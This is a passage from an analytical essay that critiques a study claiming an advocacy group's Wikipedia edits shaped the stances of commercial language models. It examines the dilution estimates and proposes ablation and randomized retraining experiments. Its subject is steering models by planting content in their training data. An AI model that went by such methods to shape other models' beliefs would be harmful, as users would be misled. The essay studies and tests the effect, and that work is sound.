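Brazilek and colleagues argue that the effect nevertheless carries over to the largest commercial models. They assume that a text's influence is proportional to the number of times training uses it and inversely proportional to the total number of training tokens. A large model trained on 15 trillion tokens would then dilute the edits 15 times as much as a model trained on 1 trillion, the figure they use for their own smaller model. They reduce this by a factor of three because developers give Wikipedia extra weight, and by another factor of three because training goes over it about three times:

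$$\frac{15}{3\times 3\times 1}\approx 1.7$$

Allowing for uncertainty, they estimate that the real dilution is a factor of two to five, and conclude that PAW's edits have already influenced the models that millions of people use. The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Dilution |
|---|---|
| Extra weight and repeated passes both count, but only in the large model | 1.7 times |
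| Extra weight and repeated passes are the same thing | 5 times |
| The smaller model's developers favoured Wikipedia just as much | 15 times |
| The comparison is with the 236 texts of the fine-tuning run | about 35 million times |

Developers often give a source extra weight by repeating it, so multiplying by three a second time may count the same repetitions twice. The third row follows from the researchers' premise that every known data mixture gives Wikipedia extra weight. If that includes the smaller model's mixture, the extra weight cancels out and the full factor of 15 applies.

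The last row matters most. MAGIC's scores and the perplexities came from fine-tuning on 236 texts, so the comparison should start from those texts, not from the trillion tokens of earlier pretraining. If each text has 200 tokens, the fine-tuning data has 47,200. Fifteen trillion tokens are about 318 million times as many, or 35 million times after dividing by nine. Either number is a poor forecast, because fine-tuning trains only a small adapter with its own learning rate, and nobody has shown that the simple rule holds over such a large range. But an estimate of two to five times is unrelated to the effects the study measured.

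The premise about Wikipedia's weight is reasonable for the published mixtures they cite, where the weight is roughly two to five. Johnson, Kaffee and Redi (2024) also write in *Wikimedia data for AI* that developers often weight English Wikipedia heavily. That doesn't show that every developer does, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the mixtures for their current models.

Brazilek and colleagues also argue that news reports, trade publications and press releases reinforce the edits by repeating the same facts. This repetition makes a model more likely to know about Olive Garden's pledge, but less likely to have needed PAW's edit to learn about it. As with ten copies of one essay, removing one source may change almost nothing when the others remain. Brazilek and colleagues add that larger models memorise more of their training data, but they cite a paper on poisoning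 web-scale datasets for this claim. Larger models also usually train on more data, and Wei and colleagues found that models memorised inserted texts less well when the training data grew.

Their third argument is that the edits are in articles on well-known companies, so models may learn to associate those companies with animal welfare in general. Neither attribution experiment tested this, because the researchers scored the sections separately from the rest of the article. The results for general queries are also slight evidence against it. If the edits had changed what the model associates with the companies more broadly, more of the edits would probably have ranked highly on other questions about those companies.

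A model can only have learned from edits that PAW made before its developer collected the training data, and the paper doesn't give their dates. One of the five named sections covers a farm bill from 2023. The researchers list GPT-4 among the models already affected, but it came out in March 2023 and is unlikely to have trained on that section.

### An experiment that would decide the question

Readers of the online summary proposed two other tests. One was to compare claims that appear on Wikipedia with claims that don't, matched by how likely they are to be true and how often they appear elsewhere. The other was to find a model whose training data included about half of PAW's edits and ask it about all of them. Both would work on a finished model without gradients. But in the second test, the missing half would probably be the most recent edits, and a model may know less about recent events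 for reasons unrelated to Wikipedia. The reader who suggested this test also pointed out that prominence outside Wikipedia could affect the result.

Other readers objected to the strategy itself. One expected Wikipedia's administrators to resist any deliberate agenda, and another thought it was wrong to influence models in this way, even with accurate information.

Retraining would avoid the problem of recent events, and the study's fine-tuning runs are short enough to repeat many times. An experiment on the five named edits could work as follows.

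1. Write questions about stance for each edit, in balanced versions. For Olive Garden, one could be "Is Olive Garden phasing out battery cages fast enough?" and a broader one "Should restaurants stop buying eggs from caged hens?" Add a factual control about whether the company has made such a promise. If only the control margin moves, the edit taught the model a fact and left its stance alone.

2. Prepare two replacements of equal length for each edit. One is a section of the same article that has nothing to do with animals. The other covers the same welfare issue in someone else's words, such as the company's own statement. The first measures the effect of having the edit at all, and the second measures the effect of PAW's version of the story.

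3. Choose eight base models from different developers and 20 seeds for each, with every seed fixing both the order of the texts and the adapter's initial weights. This gives 160 combinations.

4. For each combination, train one model on all the edits. With each kind of replacement, train five models that each lack one of the named edits, one that lacks all five, and one that lacks five other edits drawn at random. Keep everything else the same.

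This comes to 15 runs per combination, or 2,400 in total. At 59 steps each, they add up to about 142,000 steps, almost exactly the number in one full Pythia run, though the batches are far smaller.

Removing five random edits shows whether the ranking is informative. If the answer margins change as much as they do after removing the five named edits, a high MAGIC score on these queries doesn't predict an edit's effect on stance. Quirke and colleagues made a similar comparison for a model's knowledge of biology. Removing the 10% of tokens with the highest scores and retraining raised the loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%.

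With 160 pairs, the minimum detectable effect is about 0.22 times the standard deviation of the paired differences. If one edit moves the margin by 0.003, about the average gap in loss that MAGIC estimated, the experiment would detect it only if that standard deviation is below 0.014. A pilot would show whether it is that small. A conclusion about models in general would still rest on eight base models, however many seeds each one had.

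Pretraining needs a separate test, and a randomized version of the reader's proposal would help. A researcher could take a late checkpoint of an open model and continue its pretraining twice. The data would be the same except for the 108 Wikipedia articles that contain PAW's 118 edits. For each article, a coin toss would decide which run gets the edited version, as in the two-run design for 565 contested questions. Neither the date of an edit nor the fame of the company could then explain the average difference in the answer margin.
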